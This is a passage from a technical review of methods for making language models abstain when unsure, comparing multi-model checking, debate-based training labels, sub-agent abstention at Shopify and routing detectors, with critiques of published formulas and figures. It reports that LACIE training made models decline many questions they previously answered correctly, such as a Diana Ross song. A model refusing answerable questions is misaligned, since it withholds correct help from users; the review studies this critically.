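A detector trained to find the false claims among those that two probes both accepted had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A detector that used one model's internal states worked as well as one that used both. Probes trained to separate true claims from false ones did better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar data. Shared errors therefore don't seem to produce a distinctive signal in the two models' combined internal states, and checking each claim more accurately is a better way to find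 them.

### Later tests of COOPERATE and COMPETE

COOPERATE, which collects reviews of an answer, and COMPETE, which tests whether an answer survives arguments for its rivals, first appeared with models that are now far out of date. Gourabathina and colleagues tested both on four newer models and nine question sets in April 2026, alongside their own method, trace inversion. The table shows average abstain accuracy, the share of right choices between answering and abstaining:

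| | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 48.4% | 53.8% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| COOPERATE | 50.6% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| COMPETE | 51.9% | 62.4% | 51.5% | 64.8% |
| Trace inversion | 70.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 76.2% |

COOPERATE and token probabilities both averaged 55.8% across the four models, and COMPETE averaged 57.6%. COMPETE beat token probabilities by almost 9 points with Qwen2.5-32B but lost by almost 9 with the DeepSeek model.

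The token-probability method may also have measured confidence poorly. Its published formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. A model that gives one token 96% and four others 1% each would score −3.7, while a model split evenly among five tokens would appear more confident, with a score of −1.6. If the software follows this formula, COOPERATE only matched a faulty measure of confidence.

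The main comparison also lacks a system that always answers, so we can't tell whether either procedure improved on never abstaining. On questions with answers, that system's abstain accuracy would equal the model's accuracy.

Judging by the appendix, the experiment seems to use a single model to answer, write the specialist passages, review the answer and argue for the alternatives. That model has the same gaps in its knowledge in every role, so the results don't establish how well different models would check one another.

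Trace inversion takes another approach, based on the idea that a model often goes wrong by answering a slightly different question:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The same model receives only the reasoning and reconstructs the question.
3. Three separate checks compare the reconstructed question with the original. One compares numerical representations of the two texts, one asks the model if they match, and one uses a smaller model trained to detect unsupported statements.
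4. If most of the checks find a mismatch, the system abstains.

In one example, a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book a cab, and the question was who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give the answer. The reconstructed question was who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which showed that the model had replaced a question of fact with a guess based on age.

Trace inversion should work well for questions with missing details, because the model has to invent them in its reasoning. It is less clear why the method would catch a plain factual error. A model that recalls the wrong birthday still answers the question it received, so the question reconstructed from its reasoning should match the original. Yet trace inversion also had the highest score on MMLU with three of the four models. Step-by-step reasoning alone doesn't explain the advantage, since adding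 it to the other methods lowered their average scores.

Different models can also make the same error, which comparing their answers would not reveal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is. GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all answered "Quasimodo", a character in Victor Hugo's novel. The reference response is to decline to give a definite answer.

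Their method, aspect-based causal abstention, looks for disagreement within one model by asking from several angles, such as history and literature. One role proposes the angles and another removes unsuitable ones. The model then writes several lines of reasoning and samples answers for each angle. A program represents each angle's best answer as a direction in space, finds the weighted average direction, and calculates

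disagreement = Σ *α*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ ÷ Σ *α*ᵢ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the angle between answer *i* and the average direction, and *α*ᵢ is that answer's weight. If two equally weighted answers point 60° apart, each is 30° from the average, so the disagreement is 30°. The system abstains if the disagreement is too large, which it treats as conflicting knowledge. It also abstains if the average is close to statements such as "I don't know", which it treats as missing knowledge.

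The weights depend partly on an estimate of each angle's causal effect on the answer. As published, the estimate's correction term always adds up to zero, leaving only the average score of the sampled answers, so the causal theory contributes nothing to this part of the calculation. Nguyen and colleagues still report that the whole method outperformed earlier ones on four datasets. If so, the benefit probably comes from asking the question in different ways.

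### Choosing which models to combine

A designer can't choose a good second model by company name alone. Two models built on the same base are a poor choice, but models from different companies may also share many errors, especially if both are strong. Different errors alone don't justify adding a weak model, since it will disagree with many correct answers.

Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, offer a way to choose using labelled questions. They multiply each model's accuracy by the AUROC of its own uncertainty, then keep the models with the highest products. For each new question, the system shows the answer with the highest value of

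model's accuracy × (1 − its uncertainty about this answer).

The experiments used six models with up to 13 billion parameters. Accuracy was highest with five models on TruthfulQA, four on TriviaQA and three on a set of questions about news, and it fell when the rest were added. Mistral-7B was the most accurate on TruthfulQA, but each of the four models compared with it correctly answered some questions that Mistral got wrong, amounting to 7% to 16% of all the questions. Because the system always gives an answer, the results show how to pick among answers but not when to abstain.

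To decide whether a model should abstain when a second model disagrees with it, the designer needs to know how often the first model is right when the two agree and when they disagree, measured on labelled questions like those users will ask. Suppose the two models answer 200 such questions independently and disagree on 50. If the first model is right on 30 of those 50, abstaining on disagreement is worthwhile only when the answer threshold, the minimum probability of being correct that justifies showing an answer, is above 0.6. If 138 of the 150 agreed answers are right, showing them is worthwhile only when the threshold is below 0.92. The designer should also check whether the first model's own confidence works as well when answering the same share of questions, because the second model may then be unnecessary.

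The second model should answer the question before it sees the first model's answer. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, comparing the two models' independent answers worked far better than asking the second model to judge the first model's answer.

An answer is more likely to be right when both models agree on it, but how much more likely depends on the models and the questions, so the 92% in this example might not hold for a different subject. If a question has a single correct answer and the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Where a shared mistake would be serious, the system needs a check that doesn't depend on what either model learned in training, such as a search of reliable documents.

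## Can collaboration be trained into one model?

COOPERATE and COMPETE need several model calls for every question. A developer could instead use several models once, to make training data, and then run only the trained model. This saves computation but makes shared errors more harmful. If several models miss the same error when making training data, the trained model may repeat it to everyone, whereas an error they miss when checking an answer reaches only one user.

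### A speaker and a listener

People who don't know the answer to a question often judge a response by how confident it sounds. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) train a model to sound confident only when it is right, with a second model standing in for the user:

1. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, gives ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The prompt asks for a sentence or two that reflects how confident it is.
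2. A program checks each answer against the reference.
3. The program deletes the answer from the response. A listener, also Mistral-7B, then decides from the remaining wording whether to accept it.
4. Responses to the same question form pairs, and training makes the better response in each pair more likely.

The ranking within pairs is

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted.

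The second step requires reference answers, so the listener only judges tone. Oddly, the ranking places a wrong response above a right one when both sound unsure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used equal numbers of five kinds of pair, including this one, so about a fifth of the 13,785 pairs favour a wrong answer over a right one.

None of the training responses was an abstention, yet the trained models abstained much more often. Saying "I don't know" may be an extreme form of sounding unsure. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. "Correctness only" means similar training that favors right answers without taking the listener into account.

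| | Before training | Correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55 / 38–44 / 1–7 | 56 / 35 / 9 | 45 / 30 / 25 |
| Llama3-8B | 49 / 38 / 13 | 58 / 32 / 10 | 39 / 26 / 35 |
| Llama3-70B | 58 / 29 / 13 | 68 / 20 / 12 | 46 / 21 / 33 |

(The wrong answers are calculated from the other two figures. The ranges for Mistral-7B reflect a published abstention rate of 0.8% and accuracy figures that imply about 7%.)

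After LACIE training, models gave 10 to 12 fewer right answers and 8 to 14 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. LACIE did worse than correctness-only training, especially for Llama3-70B, where it gave 22 fewer right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. The untrained models were right on 33–47% of the questions on which the LACIE versions abstained. One of these questions asked for a US number one from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. Mistral-7B correctly named "Upside Down" before training, but afterwards it replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

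The effect was smaller in the chat versions of the two Llama models, which abstained on 8% and 5% of questions after training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that accuracy improved in these models, but their table shows it falling from 62% to 57% and from 74% to 73%.

These counts don't measure LACIE's main purpose, which is to make wrong answers sound unsure. Five people judged Mistral-7B's answers to about 80 trivia questions that they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the model before LACIE training and 17 after it, while the number of right answers they accepted went from 31 to 30. The test was small, but this is a far better trade-off than the abstention figures show.

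The training also carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. A judge model rated 55% of Mistral-7B's answers truthful, up from 27% before training and compared with 39% after correctness-only training. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. "I don't know" generally counts as uninformative, so abstention can explain at most about a third of the gain in truthfulness.

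### Debate as a source of labels

Other methods don't need reference answers. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from a debate between three copies of one model. Each copy answers a question, reads the others' reasoning and answers again. The most common final answer becomes the label. Training then favours the responses that reached this answer over those that didn't.

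Four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 1,500 questions from each of several maths datasets. After training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model working alone solved 46% of the competition problems in MATH, up from 23%, and 77% of the school problems in GSM8K, up from 58%. Training on reference answers gave similar results. Debate also provided better labels than a single round of voting. With a similar training method, labels from voting raised the same model's MATH score by only about 4 points.

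The main results include no measure of abstention. The method also does not train a model to abstain, because the label is always an answer. Before training, three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model reached no agreement on 46% of GSM8K questions even after debating, so the "consensus" was a random choice. After training, this fell to 20%, and unanimous agreement rose from 13% to 43%. Greater agreement is useful if the answers are right, but if wrong answers also become more uniform, sampling the model several times will reveal fewer of its errors. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify existing biases.

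In *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025), a single model trained repeatedly on the majority answers from debates stopped improving after one round and then got worse. A group of separately trained answerers and critics kept improving for five rounds, and the accuracy of the Phi-3 group on MATH rose from 58.8% to 66.0%. But that system has to run the whole group on every question, which training a single model was meant to avoid.

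### When the majority is wrong

Suppose we ask three copies of a model to name Greenland's national animal, which is the polar bear. The table compares the majority label with the labels from two rules that can assign a refusal. One rule assigns a refusal whenever the copies disagree, and the other does so unless at least two copies match the reference answer.

| Answers from the three copies | Majority label | Refuse if contested | Refuse if mostly wrong |
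|---|---|---|---|
| Three polar bears | polar bear | polar bear | polar bear |
| Two polar bears, one Arctic fox | polar bear | refusal | polar bear |
| One polar bear, two Arctic foxes | Arctic fox | refusal | refusal |
| Polar bear, Arctic fox, musk ox | random choice | refusal | refusal |
| Three Arctic foxes | Arctic fox | Arctic fox | refusal |

If all three copies make the same mistake, majority voting and the contested-question rule both train the model to repeat it, and only a comparison with the reference answer reveals the error.

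The effect on less consistent answers depends on how often the model is right. Suppose each copy is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Then

chance that the majority label is right = 3*p*² − 2*p*³,

chance that the question is contested = 3*p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.7, the majority label is right 78% of the time. At *p* = 0.3, it is right only 22% of the time, so training pushes the model further towards the answer it already gives most often. The contested-question rule assigns a refusal 63% of the time in both cases. The rule measures certainty rather than correctness, so it can't distinguish questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

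Using different models instead of copies could reveal some of the errors that copies share. With Kohli's panel of nine models, keeping only unanimous answers would remove most of the wrong labels, but it would also assign refusals to about two thirds of the items, most of which the majority answered correctly.

The developer should probably look for disagreement before any debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Refusing when the models disagree would not turn any wrong decisions into refusals at that point. The small Qwen model still disagreed with its copies after debating, so the effect isn't universal, but recording the first answers takes no extra work.

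### Telling another model why

In many commercial systems, a coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialised model, called a sub-agent. If the sub-agent merely refuses, the coordinator doesn't know whether to ask the user for details, try another sub-agent or give up. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, train sub-agents to abstain with one of four reasons:

- the request is ambiguous;
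- it lacks necessary information;
- the sub-agent doesn't have the required function;
- the request belongs with another sub-agent.

They tested this on an assistant for online merchants at Shopify. One merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The original sub-agent searched for customer tags such as "male", and the assistant reported that there were no such customers. The trained sub-agent replied that filters for gender and age were unavailable, so the coordinator could explain this and suggest filters that existed.

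Human annotators first labelled 1,202 requests, about half of which called for abstention. Xie and colleagues used these to refine the instructions for four judge models: GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges then examined requests from real use, and a request received an abstention label only if all four chose the same reason. This is the opposite of the contested-question rule, under which disagreement between models produces a refusal label. On the human-labelled requests, requiring agreement gave 96.2% precision, compared with 90.5% for the best single judge, with almost the same recall.

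The resulting training set had 12,767 requests paired with a normal output and 1,086 paired with an abstention and a short explanation. Xie and colleagues used it to fine-tune two sub-agents based on Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning raised the share of acceptable responses from 68.5% to 78.9%, while describing the four reasons in the prompt raised it to 70.5%. All the abstention examples seem to have concerned customer groups, and the sub-agent that handles those requests produced nearly all of the gain. The other sub-agent, which answers questions about shop performance, rarely needed to abstain, and its results hardly changed.

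The four judges account for only part of the improvement. Adding only the human-labelled abstentions raised the share of acceptable responses to about 75.5%. Labels from the best single judge raised it to about 76.5%, and labels on which all four judges agreed raised it to 78.9%.

In a test on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the new system's responses successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing system. When the sub-agents abstained, they were right to do so 93% of the time, but they failed to abstain in 30% of the cases where they should have.

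EARS shows how much money this approach can save. Labelling the data and training cost $3,293, excluding human annotation. Having one judge check 10 million requests would cost about $90,000, and using all four would cost about $1.83 million. However, the four reasons concern the request and the system's functions, which judges can assess from a description, so the experiment doesn't show that a panel could label missing facts equally well.

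### Predicting disagreement with a stronger model

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, leave the answering model unchanged and train a small detector instead. A weak model answers first, and the detector decides whether to pass the question to a stronger and more expensive one. To make the training data, both models answer each question several times, and a program compares the answers. From the question and the weak model's answer, the detector learns to predict

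score = chance that the strong model disagrees with this answer − chance that two of the strong model's own answers disagree.

Suppose the weak model answers "Arctic fox", and the strong model, asked ten times, answers "polar bear" eight times and "Arctic fox" twice. The disagreement between the models is 0.8. The strong model's own answers differ in 16 of their 45 pairs, or about 0.36. Subtracting this from 0.8 gives a score of 0.44. Once trained, the detector estimates this score without calling the strong model. Neither training nor use requires reference answers.

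The table shows accuracy when each system passes 20% of questions to the strong model, with one weak-model answer per question. MATH-500 contains maths problems, Spider requires database queries and AceCode requires short programs.

| | MATH-500 | Spider | AceCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 38.0% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Detector trained on the weak model's errors | 46.0% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
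| Detector trained on disagreement only | 46.4% | 60.5% | 51.8% |
| Detector trained on the full score | 51.3% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| Best possible choice of questions | 57.8% | 69.8% | 64.6% |

Disagreement worked at least as well as a training signal based on reference answers. But that signal is at a disadvantage here, because knowing that the weak model is wrong doesn't show whether the strong one will be right. The full score also beat methods that don't use reference answers on two sets of multi-step tasks, including one with 2,000 training tasks in a simulated online shop.

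The full score would be a poor way to decide when to abstain. If the strong model gives a different answer every time and none matches the weak model's, both terms are 1 and the score is 0. The system then keeps the weak model's answer because the strong model is unlikely to do better. An abstaining system should probably withhold that answer. The first term alone might work for abstention, though Noorani and colleagues measured only accuracy after routing.

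### Other models' judgements or the model's own errors?

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether training data from several models teaches abstention better than labels from a model's own errors. Three copies of Gemma 2 9B play a cooperative game. One copy receives a question and asks the other two, which can search either Wikipedia or medical abstracts. Each helper returns an answer marked as confident or unsure, and the first copy chooses between them. All three share a reward for a correct final answer, minus a small penalty for each search. The whole group can therefore lose its reward if a helper marks a wrong answer as confident.

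After training on the most successful games, the model works alone. Eisenstein and colleagues compared it with a version trained on its own answers, with right ones marked as confident and wrong ones as unsure. The second version's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better, although the difference was very small on new datasets. The game-trained model used search better than the second version on one new dataset, EntityQuestions. With Wikipedia available, it scored 0.43 on word overlap with the reference answers, while the second version scored 0.37 because it searched too rarely. The untrained model searched almost every time and scored 0.52. In all versions, an "unsure" response still contains an answer, so the experiment tests hedging rather than refusal.

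Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found a clearer benefit from combining models, but they used the models' answers to train a separate checker. They trained Qwen3-8B on marked answers from eight models to predict whether an answer is right. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of checkers each trained on a single model's answers. At a selective risk of 5%, it allowed 10.8% more coverage than a single-model checker. The shared checker was trained on about eight times as many examples as each of the others, so the variety of models may not explain all of the gain.

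Checking an answer and learning to refuse are different tasks, which can explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Cheng and colleagues, whose model learned refusal better from its own labels than from another model's. A checker is given the answer it has to judge, so it can use its knowledge of the subject. A model that learns to refuse has to identify the questions it would get wrong, and another model's errors don't predict those well.

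None of these studies compares training a model on refusals chosen by a panel with training the same model on refusals chosen from its own errors. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same number of refusals in both training sets, then measure how many right answers each version of the model loses for every wrong one it avoids.
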